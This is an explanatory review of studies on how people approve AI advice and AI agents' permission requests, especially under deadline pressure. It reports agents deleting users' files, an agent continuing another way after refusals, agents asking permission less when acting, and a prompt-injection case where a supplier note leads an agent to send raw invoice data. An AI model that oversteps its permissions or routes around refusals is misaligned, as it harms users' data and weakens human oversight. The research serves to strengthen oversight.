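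When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% from first answer to final answer after a two-second look, and by 31% after a ten-second look. The difference was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, so even a sizeable effect would have been hard to detect. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier photographs, found the same pattern, also without statistical significance. Hurrying seems more likely than not to make people accept more of a good system's rare errors. This is the most important question for approvals, but there is little direct evidence on it.

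### When relying on the advice is right

The facial-recognition system was right 92.3% of the time, and the participants knew it. With its help they were right about 79% of the time, and they would have done better at every speed by copying it. Seen this way, participants who gave the system more weight when they had less time were correcting their mistake of overruling it too often. Unlike an agent arguing for its own request, the system had no stake in whether two photographs matched.

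Stephen Rice and David Keller reported in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure followed it and did as well or better. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* found that this advantage appeared only when the target was hard to find, which makes sense because people gain little from advice about something they can see for themselves.

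*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, used the drift-diffusion model to work out how advice changes a decision. Advice mainly moved people's starting point closer to the adviser's answer. Some of the 74 participants had an AI adviser and the others a human one. Given enough time, participants leaned against the advice of an AI that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this distrust but did not make them rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than chance, so some of the distrust was misplaced. If the less accurate adviser had been worse than chance, or hostile, the same loss of distrust would have been dangerous.

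Whether trading accuracy for speed is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error does. In the alien puzzles, 40% of the AI's recommendations were wrong or inferior. From the figures above, people without time pressure got through about 47 puzzles an hour, scored about 36 points and followed bad advice about eight times. People under time pressure got through about 88, scored about 65 points and followed bad advice about 21 times. The faster pace is worthwhile in the puzzles because a wrong medicine loses at most one point. But 13 more bad approvals an hour would be far too many for an engineer whose worst error could expose every customer's billing record, however many harmless requests she also cleared.

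### Why the results disagree

Researchers have described the same experiment differently. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image in a luggage-screening task. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite the experiment as a case of people agreeing with many wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of reduced reliance under time pressure. The descriptions differ partly because "reliance" can mean agreeing with an AI, changing one's mind towards its recommendation, or accepting its errors, and any of these can change without the others.

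Experimenters also apply time pressure in different ways. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a point from earlier research that a time limit does not necessarily put people under pressure. In the experiment with 37 residents, those who were told they were behind schedule worked at almost the same pace as those who were not. By contrast, participants sped up under a time limit in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024). The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI system's opinion to help. In the timed condition, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. People without a limit took about 30 seconds anyway, but those with the timer on screen took about 20, and their accuracy fell. One participant admitted to going along with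 the AI whenever the timer was running.

People can also keep hurrying after time pressure ends. In the smaller of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working against a timer, they kept up much the same pace without one. This blurred the comparison between timed and untimed blocks, and the experiment found no significant rise in overreliance, so the researchers ran the larger experiment with separate groups. If the habit carries over to real work, a team that has spent a week approving things quickly may keep doing so after the release.

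The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is shortened. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguished the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. Less time to study did not consistently make people rely on the AI more, and the effect depended on the task. Less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

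This looks like the reverse of what Swaroop and colleagues found, but one explanation could cover both results. A person short of time may stay with whatever answer she has first. In Cao and colleagues' experiment she had her own answer first, while in the alien puzzles the AI's recommendation was on the screen from the start. An access request from an agent resembles the puzzles, because the engineer reads the request and the reasons given for it before she has formed any view. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's would put her own answer first.

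Haduong and Smith also tested a high-stakes condition, in which participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, as well as earning 50 cents for each right one. Participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Unaided people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so extra care could do little to help. In two of the three versions of the task, participants were also somewhat less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The differences in reliance were not statistically significant in the paper's models, whereas the loss of accuracy under time pressure was.

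Salatino and colleagues used a task with graver content but no real consequences. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide within 4 or 15 seconds whether to attack, with and without an AI recommendation. In the morally difficult scenarios, where attacking would endanger civilians or infrastructure and holding back might endanger allied troops, participants attacked about 60% of the time. The researchers report that neither the time limit nor the AI affected how often participants attacked. They did not analyse how often participants followed the AI. If hurried participants attacked more when it recommended an attack and less when it advised against one, the two changes could have cancelled out.

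The experiment found a clearer effect on how responsible participants felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 when they decided alone and 69 with the AI, and it was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with four. These differences are small and self-reported, and nothing in the experiment ties them to worse decisions. Still, a drop in felt responsibility is unwelcome in a procedure that depends on a named person feeling responsible for approving a request.

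Time pressure can also come from workload rather than a countdown, and for many professionals it usually does. In interviews for Alqahtani's thesis, 17 residents most often blamed the number of patients, followed by long hours and difficult senior doctors. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, separated the effect of time pressure from that of time spent on the task. Accuracy fell when people had a target of about four seconds per pair of faces. Separately, the longer they worked, the more readily they answered "same person", in a task where pairs showing different people were rare. An approver at the end of a long queue may likewise become more inclined to grant requests, even with no time limit on each one.

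### From a few seconds to a release week

Most of these experiments used decisions that take less than two minutes and AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. The assistant in the alien doctor experiment followed a script, the pathologists used an image detector, and the hotel review experiment used a simple text classifier that was right on only half of the reviews people saw. The measured rates of accepting bad advice are specific to those systems. A current agent is right far more often, which makes following it more reasonable, but it can also give a fluent reason for any request.

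Haduong and Smith's work gives an early hint of how such reasons affect decisions. One group read explanations by ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to justify the classifier's verdict. It could have argued just as readily for the opposite verdict. Without extra pressure, people who read these explanations became better at both taking good advice and rejecting bad advice. Most of that benefit disappeared when they faced the threat of losing money or a 30-second limit. An engineer reading an agent's well-written case for administrator rights at twenty to seven is under similar pressure.

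*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary software work. Forty freelance developers built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, mostly Claude and ChatGPT. Half had one hour and half had four. A language model used recordings of their screens and keystrokes to estimate how many steps each person would have needed without AI, and the researchers calculated the share of steps that the tools had saved. That share averaged 45% in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group. The one-hour group used the AI's output with little or no change in 26% of their interactions with it and rejected it in 16%, compared with 12% and 23% for the four-hour group.

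The result needs careful interpretation because the study was mainly a test of the measure. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and treated the difference between the groups as evidence that their score works. On simpler measures, such as the share of the code that came from AI, the groups differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The study did not count how many of the AI's mistakes each group let through. It quizzed the developers on how their own programs worked, and those who had handed over more of the work tended to know slightly less (a correlation of −0.15). The correlation was much stronger (−0.44) when the researchers excluded a cluster of people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code, but they identified that cluster after seeing the data.

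The developers with one hour did not report a noticeably heavier mental load than those with four (3.63 against 3.56). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which draws on the same task, reports that the pathologists' average confidence also barely changed, at 3.63 out of 5 with the countdown and 3.65 without it, although they gave the AI more weight under time pressure. If approvers are like these developers and pathologists, asking an engineer whether she feels rushed will not reliably reveal that she has started to check less.

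A release week at an AI laboratory differs from these settings in ways that could make decisions either better or worse. Bad advice was common in most of the experiments, and participants had usually learned to expect some of it. Harmful requests are probably much rarer at work, so an approver gets less practice at catching them and has less reason to look. On the other hand, she may know the system well, she will have to live with the consequences, and she can ask colleagues. A participant who runs out of time loses 50 cents, whereas the pressure on an approver lasts for days and comes from people she will work with again. She may also have helped build the system she is asked to hold back.

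The participants could not ask for more time or hand the case to someone fresher, and only they lost anything if they answered late. The engineer at the billing company can question the deadline or grant only part of what the agent requests. An experiment that let people take more time, but harmed a team waiting for their answer if they did, would resemble her situation much more closely than another experiment with a shorter countdown.

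## How people answer AI agents' permission requests

Prescribing medicine to an alien only roughly approximates deciding whether an AI agent may run a command, a decision that several groups studied directly in 2026. In the largest study, people reviewing an agent's requests approved most of the dangerous ones.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the study in August 2026, in the article that announced an automated check as the new default for most users of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew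 they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands that should have been blocked, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts before theirs appeared may have been quick to click from the start.

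Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, since testers missed about five in six even early in a session. This limits how much proposals to spare approvers' attention can help. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first and starts to miss some after 25 requests. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. If real approvers start out catching 17% of dangerous actions instead of 100%, sending them fewer requests can recover at most 12 percentage points of their catch rate.

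The testers were not working on their own code, and nobody would have to restore a deleted database, so real users might check requests more carefully. Real users might also do worse, because people tend to be more careful when they know that someone is evaluating them, and real requests are often less obviously dangerous than these were. Anthropic sells the product, and the result supports the change it was announcing. Its figures cover only dangerous commands, so they do not show how many harmless ones the testers and the classifier would each have refused. The 13.6% is a rough estimate for people clicking through prompts in the middle of other work. An engineer who stops to consider a request for administrator rights should do better, but the study does not show by how much.

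Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The classifier was still optional then, so people who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

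### What a person adds to the classifier

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the results fit in one table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, and missed 110. The person alone missed 910 and the classifier alone missed 116, so adding the person to the classifier stopped only six more commands.

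If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they blocked six. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the testers and the classifier probably tend to miss the same commands. This evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, because the classifier's misses might then come from only a handful of them. The correlation between their misses is only about 0.09, but it could not have been higher than 0.14 because their miss rates are so far apart.

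The low catch rate matters more than the overlap, though. If the pair's misses had been independent, they would have stopped about 953 commands, or 90.5%, which is hardly better. A second reader who caught half of the commands the classifier let through would have stopped another 58. A person isn't much use as a second reader unless they read far more closely than the testers did or know something the classifier does not.

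Users often have extra knowledge because they know what they meant. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The study gave testers little chance to use this kind of knowledge because they were not working on their own projects.

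This suggests asking the engineer at the billing company whether anyone meant the agent to have administrator rights over the live system, instead of whether a command is destructive, which a classifier can judge. She is better placed than the classifier to answer the question about access.

### Approvals, rejections and standing permissions

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is consistent with both good and bad judgement. If one request in 100 is harmful, an approver could approve 97 by rejecting the harmful one and two others she didn't want, or by approving the harmful one and rejecting three harmless ones. The testers' 13.6% is much stronger evidence of careless approval, because Anthropic knew which command each tester should have refused.

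Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan gives them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that plans and diffs (displays of the lines that will change in a file) give a reviewer the most information. Most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least information.

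Reviewing a plan also involves a question that users can answer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Sending back a plan also wastes little work, because the work has not started, and it often just means "do it another way". The 39% therefore shows that people disagree with plans, but it doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans they catch.

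A good plan helps only if the agent follows it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers kept control by planning with the agent, setting limits beforehand, watching it work and reviewing the result. They aimed to check efficiently rather than perfectly, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that developers in these interviews also assumed the agent would follow the plan. If the engineer grants only the permissions the plan requires, any unplanned step that needs other permissions will fail.

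Many actions never reach an approver. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% whose rules cover programs such as Python. Those rules are nearly as broad, because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

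With such a rule, one hasty click can determine the answer to hundreds of later requests. People can instead write narrower rules in plain language before the work starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests this approach experimentally.

Agents may also fail to ask when the choice is left to them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same situations in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action, and in the other it carried out the task with simulated tools. Every model paused to ask the user less often when carrying out the task, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company that relies on an agent to decide when to ask will see only some of the actions that a person should decide on.

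### What developers say they check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access. Going by these answers, the billing agent's request should get close attention or a refusal.

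Several interviewees said that delivery pressure changes how they answer permission requests. One said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything", and that they would let the agent write the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. The interviews don't show how often people do this.

The interviewees' accounts also show why software should not treat past approvals as a guide to what a user wants. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request, so a system that learned from those approvals would mistake fatigue for consent. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. Another interviewee turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell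 whether it was still respecting the refusals.

Wu and colleagues asked whether developers who review an agent's code carefully also review its actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Code and actions need separate checks because an action can do harm that doesn't show up in the code, such as sending a password to another server. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

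Among surveyed developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, and the gap remained. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it cannot establish causes, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about risks or giving them safety-critical work makes them review requests more carefully.

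Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and private data, or changes to production settings without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### What the screen shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an allowed recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

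Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
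| The same facts, arranged to show their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with so few people the true effect could range from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. This arrangement made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers using either of the two fullest screens approved 7 of 30 such requests.

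Even with the barest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The people and the requests differed, but a likely reason is that the volunteers had no other task and half of the requests were harmful. Those conditions also limit how far the results apply elsewhere. If one request in a hundred were harmful and people kept refusing at the rates for the best screen, they would stop seven or eight of the ten harmful requests in every 1,000, along with about 140 harmless ones. People would probably tire of refusing so many harmless requests and start refusing fewer of both kinds.

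The fullest screens also took about twice as long as the barest one. An extra 17 seconds matters little for a request for administrator rights, but it adds up to 11 minutes over forty routine requests. A company could keep the full screen for requests where a mistake would be serious. It should also take the facts from a recorder that logs what the agent did, as this design did, so the reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's own account.

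The software behind the screen could also block actions by itself. In a separate test with two small language models and no human reviewer, it cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

Public complaints show similar failures outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do (a few reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Among the reports that show whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved permanent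 loss.

In one report, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, then left it off for the next job. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. People write such reports because something went wrong, so the collection cannot show how often approval works.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting users decide after they can see the results. Their experimental file system holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed and accepted them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. This approach would suit the billing company's record migration better than a prompt would. But it can't undo an agent having read a password, so access to secrets still has to be decided beforehand, by a person or a rule.

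### Feeling thorough

People can also check an agent's work and be wrongly satisfied with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned that code could pass the tests without meeting every requirement.

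Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect, and their average confidence was nearly as high after those tasks as after the ones in which they fixed it. The time they spent was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had fixed the defect. They took 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. Skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

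An obvious failure appeared to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately before had a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These counts are small, and checking code is different from granting access. If approvers behave similarly, the extra care that follows an incident may fade after a few uneventful requests.

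Rushing makes it harder for people to notice that they have stopped checking. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some knew that they checked less when short of time and had decided to accept lower quality. Another said that when really busy, they might not realise they were checking less.

### Disagreement about what is risky

A miss rate makes sense only if people agree on which requests are harmful, and they often disagree. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 situations according to whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

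The students were especially divided over actions the user had not asked for, such as moving a meeting when asked only to look for clashes in a calendar. 81% of their votes were for going ahead when the user had asked for the action, compared with 53% when the user had asked for something narrower. Turan found a similar level of agreement, 0.52, on the riskiness of 125 agent actions, but the three reviewers were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict characters, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people would agree.

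Whether a borderline request is approved depends partly on who is on duty. Some apparent errors by approvers are differences of opinion about how much risk the company should take, which reading the request more closely will not settle. Any test of approvers should use requests that several people have independently judged to be clearly wrong or clearly acceptable.

### Measuring an approver

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, set out how a bank could show that human approval is real. Under their draft scheme, the logs should show reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting proposed actions, because requiring a person to click is not enough. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the scheme treats the agent as one that works on its own and asks for help only when it needs it, regardless of its settings.

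The most direct test is to plant requests with known answers. Hsu and colleagues suggest using actions that are materially wrong but harmless, which the system intercepts before it carries them out. At the billing company, a test might be a request for an administrator role when the job only requires reading invoices. If the engineer approves it, the software records a miss and grants nothing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could lead to a break, a change of duties or more training. The aim would be to detect failing attention before the engineer wrongly approves a real request.

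Such tests take a long time to measure one person's miss rate. If an engineer catches all of 20 planted requests, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To show that it is below 5%, she would have to catch 59 in a row. If one request in a hundred is a test and she answers forty a day, the first 20 tests take 50 working days. Planting tests more often would give an answer sooner, but she would come to expect bad requests and look harder than she normally does, much like the volunteers who knew that judging requests was their whole task. Pooling results across a team is quicker and requires fewer tests per person, but it can hide one very poor approver.

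The company also needs to count wrong refusals, since an approver who refuses everything never misses a harmful request. The rejection rate alone doesn't separate wrong refusals from correct ones. To find the wrong ones, the company can plant legitimate requests that look alarming, such as one to delete a temporary folder that the software will rebuild, and have a colleague review a sample of real refusals.

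Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. Three seconds may be plenty for a familiar request to read a log file, and ten minutes may mean that the approver was away. Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking for patterns instead, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when requests become more complicated. An engineer who spends the same time on a request for administrator rights as on a request to read a log has probably not examined the more serious request. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

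All of these measures can change the behaviour they are meant to record. People can wait before clicking if managers reward longer reviews, or refuse harmless requests if managers reward rejections. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who are scored separately may warn one another when a test is under way.

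Neither Anthropic's testers nor the volunteers who compared approval screens worked against a release date, so their results may not show how people answer requests under deadline pressure. To find out how its own approvers do under that pressure, a company has to plant some test requests on the evening before a release as well as at quieter times, even though each one will take a little time from people who have none to spare.

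## Experiments on the four procedures

Researchers have tested versions of all four procedures under controlled conditions, but rarely with access requests. The participants flew simulated aircraft, took bribes in economic games, argued over ten euros or treated mannequins in mock emergencies. The more closely an experiment resembles the problem facing the engineer at the billing company, the more its result matters for her.

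### A second pair of eyes

A second person should be most useful when a warning system stays silent, because either person can notice the problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), and *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Of 144 students, 48 flew a simulated aircraft alone and the other 96 flew in pairs. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and displayed the right response, but it failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that the aid sometimes erred and that the gauges and map were always right.

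On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people flying alone on either measure. The events were easy to see without an aid. In another experiment in the NASA report, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 such events, and students with one missed 2.44. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from about 84 to 89 events in 100.

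Missing 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of about 31%. If two people with that miss rate watched independently and either could raise the alarm, together they would miss about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a drop of half an event. The second student may have helped a little, but far less than an independent observer would have.

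One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. In Cheng's model, this drop in effort follows from self-interest. Another possible explanation for the flight experiment is that the co-pilots were busy, since they had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilots could press the buttons. A second approver with her own release work to finish is in much the same position, so the result probably applies to her under either explanation.

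The experiment also compared ways of getting people to check the aid's instructions. Students told in training that they could verify the instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six false ones. Those told that they had to verify them followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, and those taught about automation bias and the specific errors it causes followed 2.59. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and none of the training reduced how many unannounced events people missed. A reminder on the approval screen for the second engineer to check carefully would probably achieve little.

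### Two officials and a bribe

Adding a partner can make things worse if the partner colludes, whereas one who loafs just adds nothing. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play a corruption game for ten rounds with the same partners. A player acting as a client could send money to an official, and the experimenter tripled it. The official could turn the money down, keep it and do nothing in return, or pay a small cost to give the client a large bonus. The bonus cost outsiders more than the client and the official gained. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

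In some sessions, two officials had to decide together, and either could block the deal. If they still disagreed after a second vote and a minute of typed chat, the honest option took effect. Officials deciding alone completed a corrupt deal in 25% of cases. Pairs did so in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they split it. If each official had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, the veto would have reduced the rate to about 6%.

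The reason seems to lie in the lack of an enforceable contract. A selfish official would keep the money and do nothing, so a corrupt deal requires the client and the official to trust each other. Pairs were better at seeing that a favour in one round would bring more bribes in later ones. Each extra unit of bribe raised the chance of a deal by about 6 percentage points with one official and about 11 with two. Schikora also analysed the chat messages and concluded that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the outsiders, so the second official mostly added reasons to accept the bribe.

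Other experiments on the rule disagree. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper by Horten, compares three of them. Two found that requiring a second person increased corruption. The third, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, put the second person on the briber's side and found no effect in a single round but smaller bribes when the game was repeated. So requiring a joint decision does not always increase corruption. Schikora's officials, though, both profited from agreeing to the deal, and nobody was checking on them. Two engineers on a team that is behind schedule also both gain from approving a request, even if neither means any harm.

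A person who can report a corrupt deal seems to have a more reliable effect than one who shares in the decision. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a separate monitor was present, because participants expected the monitor to expose it. None of the other experiments comes closer to testing independent review. But the monitor worked by deterring people who knew they were doing wrong. Deterrence doesn't help an engineer who honestly misjudges a request, because she needs a reviewer who can find the mistake.

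Checking a colleague's work may also harm the checker's standing with that colleague. In an experiment by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants reported their own performance and could cheat for money, while a leader chose whether to check the reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and entrusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, leaders gained these benefits when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it was at their expense. An approver may therefore earn her team's goodwill by approving their requests with little scrutiny.

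### Ten minutes or a night

The best-known experiments on waiting use the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse low offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money, and a common explanation is that low offers make them angry.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students play the game with €10 to divide. Half of the responders answered as soon as they saw the offer, and the others first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of €1 and 16% accepted €2. With the delay, 66% accepted €1 and 75% accepted €2. Each percentage is based on only a few people, because each group had just 42 responders and many received better offers. However, the difference across all low offers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008).

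A much longer wait had less effect in a much larger experiment, for which Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) recruited 1,250 people online (*Cooling-Off in Negotiations*). Proposers could offer either an equal split or two euros out of ten, and responders could change their answer a day later. When the stakes were cash, 40 of 94 responders refused the unfair offer at first and 37 still refused it the next day. When the stakes were lottery tickets with the same average value and a chance of winning €500, refusals fell from 31 of 112 responders to 23, a statistically significant drop.

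Among other differences between the experiments, responders in the online experiment had already answered before the wait began, while Grimm and Mengel's responders had not committed themselves to anything. This could matter for approvers because people may not like to reverse themselves. If that reluctance explains the gap, a company should make the engineer wait before she first answers, because a chance to reconsider a grant the next day would change few decisions, and by then the agent would have used its new rights.

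In both experiments, waiting also made people say yes more often. An engineer annoyed by an agent's fifth request may refuse it immediately but grant it after a ten-minute wait. Whether that is an improvement depends on the request. The ultimatum game has no wrong answer, so the experiments could show that decisions changed but not that they improved.

A wait that remedies anger will not necessarily help with haste or missing information. Anger fades on its own. Grimm and Mengel used three questionnaires, one on tastes such as favourite colours, one on reasoning puzzles and one on social justice, and the choice of questionnaire made no detectable difference. Missing information does not turn up by itself, and haste may even get worse. If the nine o'clock release time stands, an hour's wait leaves the engineer an hour less to deal with whatever she finds. These experiments did not test a wait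 that also moves the deadline, or one that somebody spends reading the logs.

### Checklists for a crisis

Pre-commitment has much stronger support when experts write the rules for an emergency they foresaw. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), 17 operating-room teams from three American institutions went through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Each team handled half of its crises with checklists and half from memory. Teams missed 6% of the lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with the checklists, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result.

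*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes similar trials. In a simulated intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key steps teams performed from seven to nine. On a simulated surgical ward, an aid cut the share of critical steps missed from 33% to 10%.

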